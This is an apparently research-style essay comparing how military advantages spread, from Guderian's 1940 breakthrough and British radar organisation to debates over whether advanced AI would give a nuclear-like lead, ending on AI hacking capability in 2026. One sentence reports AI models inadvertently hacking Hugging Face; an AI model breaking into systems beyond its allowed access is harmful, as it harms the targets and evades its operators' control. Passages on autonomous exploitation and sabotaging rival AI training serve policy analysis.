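Guderian's tanks reached the English Channel on May 20, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. His superiors had ordered him to halt on the way, but he kept going and called it a "reconnaissance in force", as Jennings (2024) recounts in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*. Jennings also credits supply. The high command had given Kleist's group three extra truck units, which carried 4,800 tons, so that the tanks didn't have to wait for the railways.

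### Was there a plan for blitzkrieg?

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, argues that Germany had no blitzkrieg strategy before the war. In *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (Frieser, 2022), first published in 1995, he writes that German leaders expected a war of years, like the First World War, and planned their economy for it. Arms production supports his argument. In December 1939 Hitler's most urgent demand was to triple the output of ammunition, which is what a country needs for a war of attrition. The word *blitzkrieg* existed before the war, but German officers rarely used it, and it became a popular explanation only after the victory over France.

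Frieser sees the attack through the Ardennes as a desperate gamble by a country that couldn't expect to win a long war against Britain and France. It could easily have failed. If French bombers had caught the columns there, or Lafontaine had attacked on the evening of May 13, Guderian might have lost days. Hitler didn't trust the success. Franz Halder, the chief of the army staff, wrote in his diary on May 17 that Hitler was "terribly nervous" and wanted to hold the army back.

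Some critics think Frieser attributes too much to chance. Quarterly Review points out that the Germans had deliberately put radios in their tanks and had trained officers for years to seize opportunities, so their system was meant to produce acts like Guderian's disobedience at Sedan. Guderian had also described much of the method in a 1937 book. HistoryNet's reviewer, who admires Frieser, remarks that the campaign in the book still sounds a lot like blitzkrieg.

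Both sides can be right because they are talking about different levels of war. Germany had no blitzkrieg strategy, meaning a national plan to win short wars with tanks, but it did have a practiced doctrine for how a division or a corps should fight. The blitzkrieg model depends only on the doctrine. But Frieser's argument does weaken the model's prediction that the better-organized side wins. In 1940 better organization gave Germany a chance to win quickly but did not guarantee it.

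### Why did Germany adapt and France not?

Barry Posen, a political scientist, argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom reform themselves, and that politicians make them do it when the balance of power looks dangerous. In his account, Hitler backed the tank enthusiasts against cautious generals. French leaders, who knew that Germany was stronger, wanted a defensive doctrine that would save their strength until allies could share the burden. If Posen is right, a lead in organization may be easy to lose, because a single scare could push a rival's government into forcing the same changes.

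Hitler did matter. He asked about an attack through the Ardennes before he heard of a similar proposal by General Erich von Manstein, who usually gets the credit for the plan. But the army had begun working on mobile warfare under Seeckt, a decade before Hitler took power, which is evidence against the idea that a civilian had to force the army to adopt it.

Elizabeth Kier puts more weight on officers' beliefs. In *Imagining War* (Kier, 2017 edition), she argues that civilians set limits, such as how long conscripts serve, and that a military's culture determines how it responds to them. French officers assumed that short-service conscripts could only defend. General Chauvineau thought that attacking at the start of a war would require men who had served at least four years. The German army also had to absorb huge numbers of new soldiers after 1933, but it didn't conclude that they could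 only defend. If Kier is right, money and political pressure may not be enough for an army to catch up, since it can respond to both and still keep the beliefs that hold it back.

Douglas Porch disagrees with her about the cause of the defeat, arguing in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (Porch, 2000) that French and British doctrine was sound enough and that the armies carried it out badly. At Sedan, doctrine and execution are hard to separate. French doctrine called for a counterattack and Lafontaine had the troops for one, so his delay was a failure of execution. But he had spent his career in an army that taught officers to wait until everything was ready. Even if Porch is right, the explanation is still organizational, though training would matter more than ideas.

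Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out, because there was only one campaign and nobody can say how often the same two armies would have produced the same result. If the two squads from the 10th Panzer Division had drowned, historians might now consider German methods reckless.

The case for organization avoids the circularity in adoption-capacity theory because it doesn't depend on the outcome alone. Before May 1940, anyone could have counted the radio operators, read the manuals or checked when France formed its armored divisions. The theory's use of an army's age as a measure is less convincing, because the Red Army was even younger than the German army and had just wrecked its own armored forces.

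### How long did the advantage last?

By 1936 the Red Army had the most advanced written doctrine of any army. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and his colleagues had worked out how to attack the whole depth of an enemy's defenses with tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft together. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937 and over the next four years imprisoned or executed at least a fifth of the officer corps. In 1939 a commission ordered some of the large tank units broken up. In August of that year Georgi Zhukov, one of Tukhachevsky's best students, used 469 light tanks in a combined arms attack that surrounded a Japanese division in Mongolia, but few other commanders could have done it.

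Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with 3,350 tanks and 650,000 horses. At first the method worked even better than in France, and on July 3 Halder thought the campaign already won. But in France the tanks had to cover only about 150 miles from the Meuse to the Channel, and the Allies had the sea at their backs. Moscow was about 600 miles from the German starting line, and the Soviet armies could retreat or raise new divisions behind it. German plans required trucks to haul supplies twice as far as supply officers thought feasible. The tanks outran the infantry, which let many surrounded troops escape. The planners had assumed a campaign of 9 to 17 weeks and had no good plan for a longer one.

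Success had also made the Germans worse at learning. They had studied their mistakes in Poland closely but showed little interest in doing the same after France, and they came to believe their own newsreels. As Frieser sees it, the Germans had improvised the blitzkrieg that succeeded in France, and they failed when they planned one for Russia.

Germany's enemies were studying its new methods. The Soviet theorist Georgii Isserson finished an analysis of them in June 1940, while France was still fighting. The United States set up a separate armored force the next month. Britain, which had stopped the German air force that summer with the help of radar, took longer to get its tanks, infantry and guns to work together.

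Later in the war, Germany still had very skilled tank crews, but its enemies used much the same methods and built far more tanks. In November 1942, two and a half years after Sedan, Soviet tank and mechanized corps surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. The British won at El Alamein, in Egypt, the same month. In August 1944 American armored divisions raced east across France, the opposite direction from Guderian's advance in 1940.

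## Why did radar depend on the organization around it?

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their echoes from aircraft or ships. The delay before an echo returns gives the object's distance, and the antennas give a rougher idea of its direction and height. Researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were working on radar by the early 1930s, and in 1939 the best German sets were better than nearly all the British ones. But in the summer of 1940 only Britain could reliably use radar to send fighters to meet a bombing raid, because it had spent four years building an organization to do that.

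### From Daventry to Chain Home

British radar grew out of an inquiry into death rays. In January 1935 a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for ways to defend the country against bombers. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, calculated that a ray strong enough to stop an aircraft would need far too much power. But Post Office engineers had noticed that aircraft reflected their radio signals, and on February 12 Watson Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins wrote a paper on detecting bombers this way. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Wilkins also suggested a central room for plotting the reports and a device to mark friendly aircraft, so part of the organization had been proposed before the first trial.

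That trial took place two weeks later near Daventry, in central England, where Watson Watt and Wilkins detected a nearby aircraft with existing radio equipment. Hugh Dowding, who oversaw research for the Royal Air Force (RAF), immediately found £12,300 for development. By the end of July the researchers could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away, according to the official history *Operational Research in the R.A.F.* In December the Treasury paid for the first five stations of Chain Home, a line of radars along the coast.

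In 1936 Dowding took over the new Fighter Command. He and Tizard had a small team practice interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, to see what fighters could do with the warning radar would give. The existing procedures failed at almost every step, from sorting out contradictory reports to guiding the pilots. Trials meant to last a few months went on for about two years.

Some of the solutions were simple. At first, controllers calculated the fighters' course with trigonometry and mechanical calculators, which was slow. Tizard told them to imagine the bombers and the fighters at the two bottom corners of an isosceles triangle. If both flew at the same speed, and the controller sent the fighters at the same angle to the base as the bombers, they would meet at the top. By the end of 1936, more than 90 percent of practice interceptions succeeded when the bombers' height was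 known and didn't change.

Scientists kept working alongside the officers, which was unusual. They found that airmen who had watched the radar screens for a few hours a day over six months read them better than the scientists did. During the air exercises of 1939, the scientists noticed that controllers often lost track of a raid as it passed from one section to the next, and recommended giving one officer the sole job of preventing this. By September 1939, telephone lines linked 18 Chain Home stations to Fighter Command, and the government had placed radar contracts worth £10 million.

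Radar filled a gap in an organization that already knew what it would do with the information. Alexander's *'Despised and Neglected'?* traces this organization to the defense of London in 1917–18 and argues that Britain developed its air defenses continuously from 1922. In the London system, observers telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff moved markers on a large map and passed the information to regional control rooms. The system lacked early warning, which radar later provided. The publisher's description of David Zimmerman's *Radar* (2013) says that most studies look only at the technology. It calls the creation of the radar system in just five years one of the century's most remarkable technical achievements, but the organization predated those five years.

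The result is usually called the Dowding system, but Katharine Campbell argues that other officers deserve more credit, above all her father, Sholto Douglas, who coordinated the first interception experiments from the Air Ministry.

### A raid on southern England

A typical raid in August 1940 shows how the system worked. Suppose a formation of German bombers is flying toward the English coast at about 250 miles an hour.

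A Chain Home station detects the formation about 80 miles away, the average range given in Dowding's official report, *The Battle of Britain* (1946). The operator can measure the distance to within a mile or two, but an error in direction could put the formation up to 20 miles from its real position. The next station, some 30 miles along the coast, also detects it but gives a different position. Both telephone the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London.

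The filter room's staff had to turn these reports into one track. They trusted the distances and mostly ignored the directions. If one station put the formation 80 miles away and another put it at 70, the formation had to be where a circle with an 80-mile radius around the first station crossed one with a 70-mile radius around the second.

Height was harder to settle. Early in the war, one station put a German plane at 5,000 feet, but a scientist in the filter room judged from the other evidence that it was at 18,000, and the fighters found it there. The staff had only rough rules for estimating the number of aircraft. If one station reported one and another reported three, they were to believe the higher figure.

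Filter room staff also had to check whether the aircraft were German. Liaison officers in the room knew where British bombers and patrol planes were flying, and during 1940 British aircraft began to carry a device that gave their radar echoes a distinctive shape. Dowding thought telling friend from enemy was the filter room's most important and most difficult task.

Once the staff had a track, they telephoned it to all three levels of command simultaneously. Radar information could reach the lower levels in as little as four minutes, while the bombers flew about 17 miles. If it was unclear which group, or region, should deal with a raid, Fighter Command decided. The group commander chose a sector (an area with one or more airfields) and decided how many fighters to send, and the sector commander picked the squadrons. A squadron at "readiness" could take off in five minutes and one at "stand-by"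 in two. So if nobody hesitated, the fighters could be in the air about ten minutes after the first echo, with the bombers still some 40 miles from the coast.

Chain Home faced the sea, so the Observer Corps had to follow the bombers by sight and sound once they crossed the coast, about nineteen minutes after the first echo. Its members telephoned reports to their own centers, which passed them to the sectors and groups. The plotters changed the color of their counters every five minutes and removed them after fifteen so that old information wouldn't mislead anyone.

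The sector controller also had to know where his own fighters were. One aircraft in a formation automatically sent a radio signal for 15 seconds of every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it. The controller then directed the pilots toward the enemy using a simple code. "Vector 230" meant a compass course of 230 degrees, and "Angels 18" meant 18,000 feet. When Dowding realized that the Germans were listening, he had controllers give a height 3,000 feet too low, and more than once British fighters dived on Germans who had come to ambush them.

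Airminded's *The widening margin* estimates that radar raised London's warning time to about 40 minutes, assuming a range of 120 miles. With Dowding's average of 80 miles, the same calculation gives about half an hour, still far more warning than observers on the coast could give.

### How well did it work?

The system had many faults. Chain Home missed aircraft below 1,000 feet, so the RAF added smaller stations to watch for them. Dowding admitted that estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Mass raids could overload the filter room, and at the end of 1940 Fighter Command split the room's work among the groups. Finding good staff was also difficult. The RAF's selection center had only a vague idea of what the job required and sent stockbrokers, whom the RAF history describes as highly capable but unsuited to the work.

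Historians disagree about how much radar and the system around it affected the outcome of the Battle of Britain. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* counts radar's "pivotal role" in the battle among its myths. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study acknowledges that German attacks on airfields might have beaten the RAF if the Germans hadn't switched to bombing London in September 1940. But without radar, Dowding would have had to keep fighters constantly in the air and hope they met the enemy, and he had too few pilots for that. The system was probably necessary for Britain's victory, but not sufficient.

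Britain's own antiaircraft guns are a better test of the organization. The army developed radar for them, but nobody worked out how to connect the radars to the guns, and crews had to improvise links during the first month of the battle. Unlike Dowding, the War Office didn't want scientists advising on how to use their inventions. In the autumn of 1940 the guns fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed. Physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues then found a way to turn radar readings into a smooth track that gunners could use. By the spring of 1942, with radar-directed guns and searchlights, it took 1,830 shells to destroy an aircraft. Some of that improvement came from better equipment, but the army's slow start shows that having the scientists and the radar wasn't enough even in Britain.

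### German radar without a filter room

Germany's main early-warning radar, Freya, could detect aircraft at about 100 kilometers. The electronics company Telefunken designed a second radar, the Würzburg, to aim antiaircraft guns. It measured height as well as distance and direction, and no other country had a better radar for aiming guns until 1942 or 1943.

The German navy had paid for the work that led to Freya and kept it secret from the air force. When Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, saw it in July 1938, he was furious, and the navy told him to invent his own radar. He ordered some Freyas anyway. Some airmen were less keen, and General Ernst Udet reportedly told the Würzburg's designer that it would "take all the fun out of flying."

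By the autumn of 1939 Germany was building a line of eight Freya stations and three naval radars. The air force treated them as a way to use fewer human observers and connected them to the observers' telephone network, which was too slow and carried too little information. The air force had no filter room, and each air district defended its own targets. At night, controllers sometimes received reports of aircraft noise that came from their own fighters, and sent up more fighters to attack them.

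On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers heading for the North Sea port of Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers left. On December 18, 1939, the Germans reacted in time, and only 10 of 24 British bombers got home. So even a badly organized defense could sometimes gain a lot from radar, at least against a small daylight raid. Germany didn't put its warning system, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944.

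Incompetence is only part of the explanation. The historian Alan Beyerchen, whose chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* is a main source for the Pentagon study, points out that Germany was preparing to attack, so it cared more about radio than radar. Britain had feared bombers since the First World War. Gilli and Gilli found the same difficulty in adoption-capacity theory, since a force may fail to adopt something because it can't or because it doesn't yet see the need.

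### Opana, December 7, 1941

The United States had less excuse at Pearl Harbor. British officers had been sharing their radar methods with the Americans for more than a year, and the US Army had placed six mobile radars around Oahu. On the morning of December 7, 1941, the operators at Opana, in the north of the island, detected the Japanese aircraft near the limit of the set's 150-mile range. They reported the aircraft to the information center and tracked them for almost half an hour.

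Only two people were on duty at the center, which was supposed to plot the reports and direct fighters. The senior one had stood just one watch before. He had no equipment for identifying aircraft and no list of expected flights, so he decided that the echoes were American B-17 bombers and didn't call the fighter headquarters. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study adds that a call might not have helped, because the fighters weren't on an alert that allowed a quick takeoff. The historian Timothy Wolters called the system "almost predestined for failure."

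The US Navy learned much the same lesson at sea. In late 1942 it fought five major night battles off Guadalcanal, in the South Pacific. It had better radar than the Japanese, and had it on more ships, but suffered heavy losses to Japanese crews trained for night fighting. In 1943 the navy began giving its ships a combat information center, a room where sailors combined radar readings with every other report. In October 1944 American ships that used these centers destroyed a Japanese force at night in the Surigao Strait, in the Philippines.

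### The cavity magnetron

The cavity magnetron is the strongest case for invention. It is small enough to hold in one hand and generates powerful radio waves about 10 centimeters long. Chain Home's waves were more than 10 meters long and needed huge antennas. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and need only an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft, but until 1940 nobody could make them strong enough. Earlier devices generally produced about 10 watts, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024), and in 1939 no country had a compact one that could produce 10,000 watts.

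John Randall and Harry Boot built their cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham without fully understanding how it worked. Germany had tried short waves too, but it lacked a strong enough source and enough engineers, and in January 1939 it officially decided to concentrate on longer waves. Better organization of the existing German radars couldn't have closed the gap in short-wave radar.

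In September 1940 Tizard's mission took the magnetron to the United States. Within a month the Americans were planning a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laboratory developed 150 radar systems during the war, including sets for finding surfaced submarines, aiming guns and fighting at night.

Airborne radar had started to work without the magnetron. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. New longer-wave radars on the ground and in the fighters, along with new methods of control, cut that to 47. According to an official report in The London Gazette, airborne radar "solved only half the problem", because a controller on the ground first had to bring the fighter within three miles of the bomber.

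The war against German submarines also began to turn with an older radar set. It could detect a surfaced submarine 10 to 20 miles away but not within three-quarters of a mile, and at night a pilot that far away still couldn't see the target. From June 1942 some aircraft carried a powerful searchlight to light up the target over this last stretch. The submarines had once sunk 96 ships without losing one of their own, and the older radar had helped bring this down to 10 ships for each submarine lost.

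In early 1943 patrol aircraft began using magnetron radar, which the submarines' warning receivers couldn't detect. By spring the ratio was 0.8 ships per submarine. The Pentagon study credits codebreaking, radar, searchlights and scientific study of tactics together, so the magnetron's share is uncertain but probably large.

The magnetron's users still had to learn new methods. The US Navy started a night-fighting program in April 1942 with radars from the Massachusetts laboratory, and its first squadron reached the Solomon Islands in August 1943. Pilots had to practice turning, climbing and changing speed abruptly on instruments alone while they chased a plane they couldn't see.

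### One technology, both models

Chain Home fits the blitzkrieg model well. Britain took four and a half years after the Daventry trial to build a dependable system, and Germany took about as long again to build a comparable command, even though it had good radars from the start. The magnetron is closer to the nuclear model. Germany couldn't match it until after a British bomber carrying a magnetron radar crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943. German engineers had a copy ready for testing within six months of the crash.

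Neither lead lasted more than about five years, but they ended differently. German engineers got most of what they needed to copy one radar from a single captured set, but a captured Chain Home station would have helped them much less because the filter room, telephone lines and trained controllers were elsewhere.

Even the older kind of radar needed little reorganization when one crew could both see the echo and act on it. In December 1939 the German warship *Graf Spee* used radar to aim its guns more accurately at three British cruisers. The captain needed only a working set and someone who could repair it, not a filter room. Repairs could still be difficult. When the radar broke down that October, the crew took a week to fix it because the navy had kept the manuals ashore for secrecy.

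## Why do some expect advanced AI to follow the nuclear model?

Most people who expect AI to follow the nuclear model think it will invent weapons rather than be a weapon itself. If an AI system could do decades of military research in a few years, its owner might get something as decisive as the atomic bomb and use it before any rival caught up. This argument is fairly convincing about research but much less so about what happens afterward, because most of the weapons people have in mind would need factories, sensors and trained crews as well as a good design.

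### "Manhattan Project 2"

The comparison spread quickly through American politics. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He forecast that the US government would end up running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". His department has also posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to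 Armageddon?*

Writers have likened AI to electricity, contact with aliens and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. She thinks it is misdirecting American policy, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She does find the comparison useful for showing how much power one person can hold. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions.

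The historian Adam Tooze objected to the comparison in an October 2026 *Financial Times* column, published in Arabic under a title that means "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". He pointed out that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilization, and that the danger to humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The Manhattan Project was also a government program, while AI grew out of private companies that sold search and advertising. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter essay from the same week, he added that such analogies mislead people by comforting them. Everyone knows the world survived the nuclear arms race, so comparing AI to it implies that AI will turn out well too.

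These arguments are mostly about who builds AI and how dangerous it is. They don't settle whether armed forces would have to change to use it, since a private company could invent something that any air force could use immediately.

The academic literature has much the same gap. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four groups: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. No group covers how armies adopt inventions, partly because she was looking for works on governance. Most of the scholars agree that AI is too general a technology for the whole competition to count as an arms race. Hatz still defends the comparison because it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It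 supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead might fail as the Baruch Plan did. None of these uses requires AI to give military power as quickly as the bomb did.

### From a better model to a wonder weapon

The case for the nuclear model needs a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

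1. One developer builds AI that can do most research by itself, and pulls ahead of the others.
2. This AI speeds up military science far beyond what any rival can manage.
3. The research produces a wonder weapon.
4. The weapon's owner can use it before rivals copy it, counter it or attack first.

All four steps have to happen. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole argument only about a 24 percent chance, which is still very high for something so important.

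In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, explain how one developer might pull ahead. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade's worth of AI research in a year. By the time a rival six months behind reached the same starting point, the leader would have made five years' worth of further progress.

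A lead of a few months matters much more if AI improves in sudden jumps than if it improves gradually as developers spend more. Jason Pruet and his colleagues at OpenAI, who interviewed senior American security officials and experts for *AI and International Security* (2026), draw this distinction but don't say which pattern they expect. They note that models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time, so whoever reaches one important threshold first may reach many of them first. But they also note that many groups are not far behind the leaders, and that copying could narrow the gap further.

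### A century of submarine hunting in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use missile submarines to illustrate the effect of faster military science. These submarines deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, reaching the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers expected by the end of the submarine's life.

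This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it draws on real research. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can detect very small disturbances of this kind, but the known ones have to be kept very cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. Some researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Others use it to pick out faint magnetic signals from the background and combine them with other evidence.

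Many experts consider a tenfold speedup in technological progress possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Microsoft's chief executive has said that the company wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold speedup. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, however, worry that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the case for faster science was getting stronger every day.

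Undersea sensing would probably speed up less than mathematics, though. Someone has to make a new superconductor, build it into a sensor and test at sea whether the sensor can tell a submarine from a wreck. AI could plan better trials and learn more from each, but it wouldn't make the voyages faster.

### What might the weapon be?

Hendrycks and colleagues separate two levels of advantage. A country with the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", could defeat other countries in most kinds of war but couldn't stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and much better drones. The higher level is a "strategic monopoly", in which one country can disarm its nuclear rivals or shoot down whatever they fire. That might take sensors that make the oceans transparent,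 a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defense that works.

A wonder weapon might also take the form of better planning. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. If one side can reliably look eight decisions ahead and the other only five, the first can set traps that the second can't see. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a sudden difference if it let one side see past the depth of a typical trap. This would need much less new equipment than a missile defense. But war would have to be orderly enough for anyone to see eight decisions ahead, which seems doubtful.

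Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage any project that came close to giving one country a strategic monopoly, by hacking the model's training, tampering with chips or, as a last resort, firing missiles at data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They take the nuclear comparison further than almost anyone, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot it and China would be unlikely to wait quietly for the result.

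The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. The United States never attacked the Soviet bomb program, and it seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but didn't. But sabotage by computer is cheaper and easier to deny than bombing, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

They also accept much of the blitzkrieg model. They write that a country can make a breakthrough and still fall behind, as Britain did after introducing the tank. Even if a superintelligence worked out how to build a complete missile defense, how quickly a country could build it might depend on its existing industry.

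### Weisiger's reply

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks even a country with AGI would gain less than this argument suggests. His *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) deals separately with AI that makes better decisions and AI that makes faster ones.

Better decisions can only help so much against a competent enemy, who avoids being predictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time can't be outguessed, however clever the opponent is. Weisiger thinks war is often like this, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. In 1940 an AGI might have found the attack through the Ardennes sooner than the German generals did, but the attack would still have been a gamble. On the battlefield, defenders who spread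 out, hide and trade ground for time are very hard to break through, and even the best way through them brings heavy losses. A new military AI might also have blind spots that the enemy would work hard to find. Weisiger considers hacking the most plausible exception, but doubts that it could leave a country defenseless.

Speed might help more, since AI could direct swarms of drones faster than people can react. Weisiger argues that opponents respond to every advantage. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army using AGI would constantly have to replace its drones and vehicles, and its factories would limit what the AI could achieve. AI well short of AGI would also provide much of the benefit of speed, so a modern rival without AGI wouldn't be helpless.

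Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government trying to disarm a nuclear power as long as "hiding nukes is easier than finding them" and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. Victory in battle also might not achieve much politically. The United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq despite having ample military power, and he expects that people who suspected AI propaganda would resist an occupier even harder.

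He concludes that getting military AI first brings fairly small advantages, and that the race for it will be destabilizing only if leaders believe otherwise.

### How good is the reply?

Unpredictability stops protecting a country if its rival gains an option that beats everything the country can do. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random no longer helps if the opponent gets a fourth move that beats the other three. Being harder to predict would not help against a wonder weapon either, just as it could not have saved Hiroshima from the atomic bomb.

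The drone war in Ukraine may also be a poor guide to countermeasures, because both sides have been inventing at roughly the same speed. If one side did ten years of research in the time the other did one, it could have several new weapons ready before the enemy had countered the first. Something like this happened in 1943 with magnetron radar, which Germany copied only after its submarines had begun to lose badly.

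On nuclear deterrence, Weisiger assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, which is part of what the other side disputes. The submarine example is about how that might change. But he is right that the attacker has to be nearly perfect. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent for each, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives, and one could destroy many cities. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since a sensor that finds one submarine will probably find the others. A navy could test the sensor by tracking submarines in peacetime, but it could never rehearse sinking them all at once.

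The victim would also be trying to hide better. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or build a leakproof missile defense, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that fear of a disarming strike, justified or not, could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Weisiger would probably agree, since he also thinks leaders' beliefs could cause the harm.

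His reply is strong against a strategic monopoly but weaker against subnuclear dominance, which doesn't require anyone to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country with much better drones and cyberweapons could do terrible damage to a non-nuclear country, or win a limited war against a nuclear one. It is less clear what it could gain politically. The United States won few concessions from Stalin when it had an atomic monopoly, though it had few bombs at the time.

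### What would someone still have to build?

Factories and crews are the most serious problem for the wonder-weapon argument. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) that AGI would be information technology, which has military effects only once somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure. She notes that people compared earlier technologies of this kind to nuclear weapons too, and that scholars found those comparisons misleading. The proposed wonder weapons differ a lot in how much hardware they need:

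| Proposed weapon | What AI might supply quickly | What the owner would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on computer networks | Software flaws and ways to exploit them | Access to the networks, and forces ready to take advantage |
| Deeper planning | Better plans, and traps for the enemy | Commanders who trust the plans and units that can carry them out |
| Transparent ocean | Sensor designs, better analysis of signals | Sensors across whole oceans, and weapons near every submarine |
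| Finding mobile launchers | Better analysis of images and signals | Satellites, and weapons that arrive before the launchers move |
| Drone swarms | Control software and new designs | Factories, parts, and replacements for heavy losses |
| Missile defense | A workable design | Radars, interceptors and the industry to make them |

The bomb was easy to field partly because the Air Forces already had a plane to carry it. The AI inventions most like it would therefore be software for equipment that armed forces already own. One example might be a program that finds submarines in the signals that existing undersea sensors collect. A navy could install such a program far sooner than it could build thousands of new sensors.

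Even then, someone has to act on the result. Nobody acted on the radar warning before Pearl Harbor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, similarly told the OpenAI researchers that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it. He compared an armed force that couldn't do this to a person with a wired jaw sitting in front of a feast.

A missile defense is at the other extreme. Even if AI produced a perfect design, a country would still have to build the radars and interceptors and train people to run them. Rivals could probably see much of this happening and would have time to respond, or to attack before it was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union took this danger seriously enough to limit their missile defenses by treaty in 1972.

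## Have AI's gains in hacking and codebreaking turned into power at once?

Hacking and codebreaking are the strongest case for the nuclear model, because they need almost none of the factories and crews that a missile defense would. AI became much better at both in 2026. But no government has visibly gained a military advantage from this so far, and the main publicly known result has been a rush to strengthen defenses.

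Hacking usually means using a flaw in software to get into a computer. Codebreaking means defeating cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anyone with a program that does either can copy it in seconds and reach most targets over the internet. The Army Air Forces needed a new bomber and an island base to deliver the atomic bomb, whereas hackers use networks that their targets built. A break-in may even happen without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

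### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found flaws in software and exploited them without human help. The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let those organizations secure their software first.

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. The flaw may be a few lines of code that mishandle an unusual input, and exploiting it means turning that mistake into a reliable way to break into a system. Improving only at exploitation is still dangerous, because many organizations take months to install fixes for publicly known flaws. But an armed force would most want to enter well-maintained networks, which usually requires flaws the defenders haven't found yet.

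A defender who finds a security flaw first can fix it, and then no attacker can use it. Project Glasswing has no nuclear equivalent, because owning atomic bombs did not make American cities harder to destroy.

The defenders' head start was short. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories, such as Microsoft, sell security products and so had a commercial interest in the warning. But a few days later OpenAI said its own Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Within five months of Anthropic's announcement,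 a second American company had a model it considered too dangerous to release in full.

### HAWK

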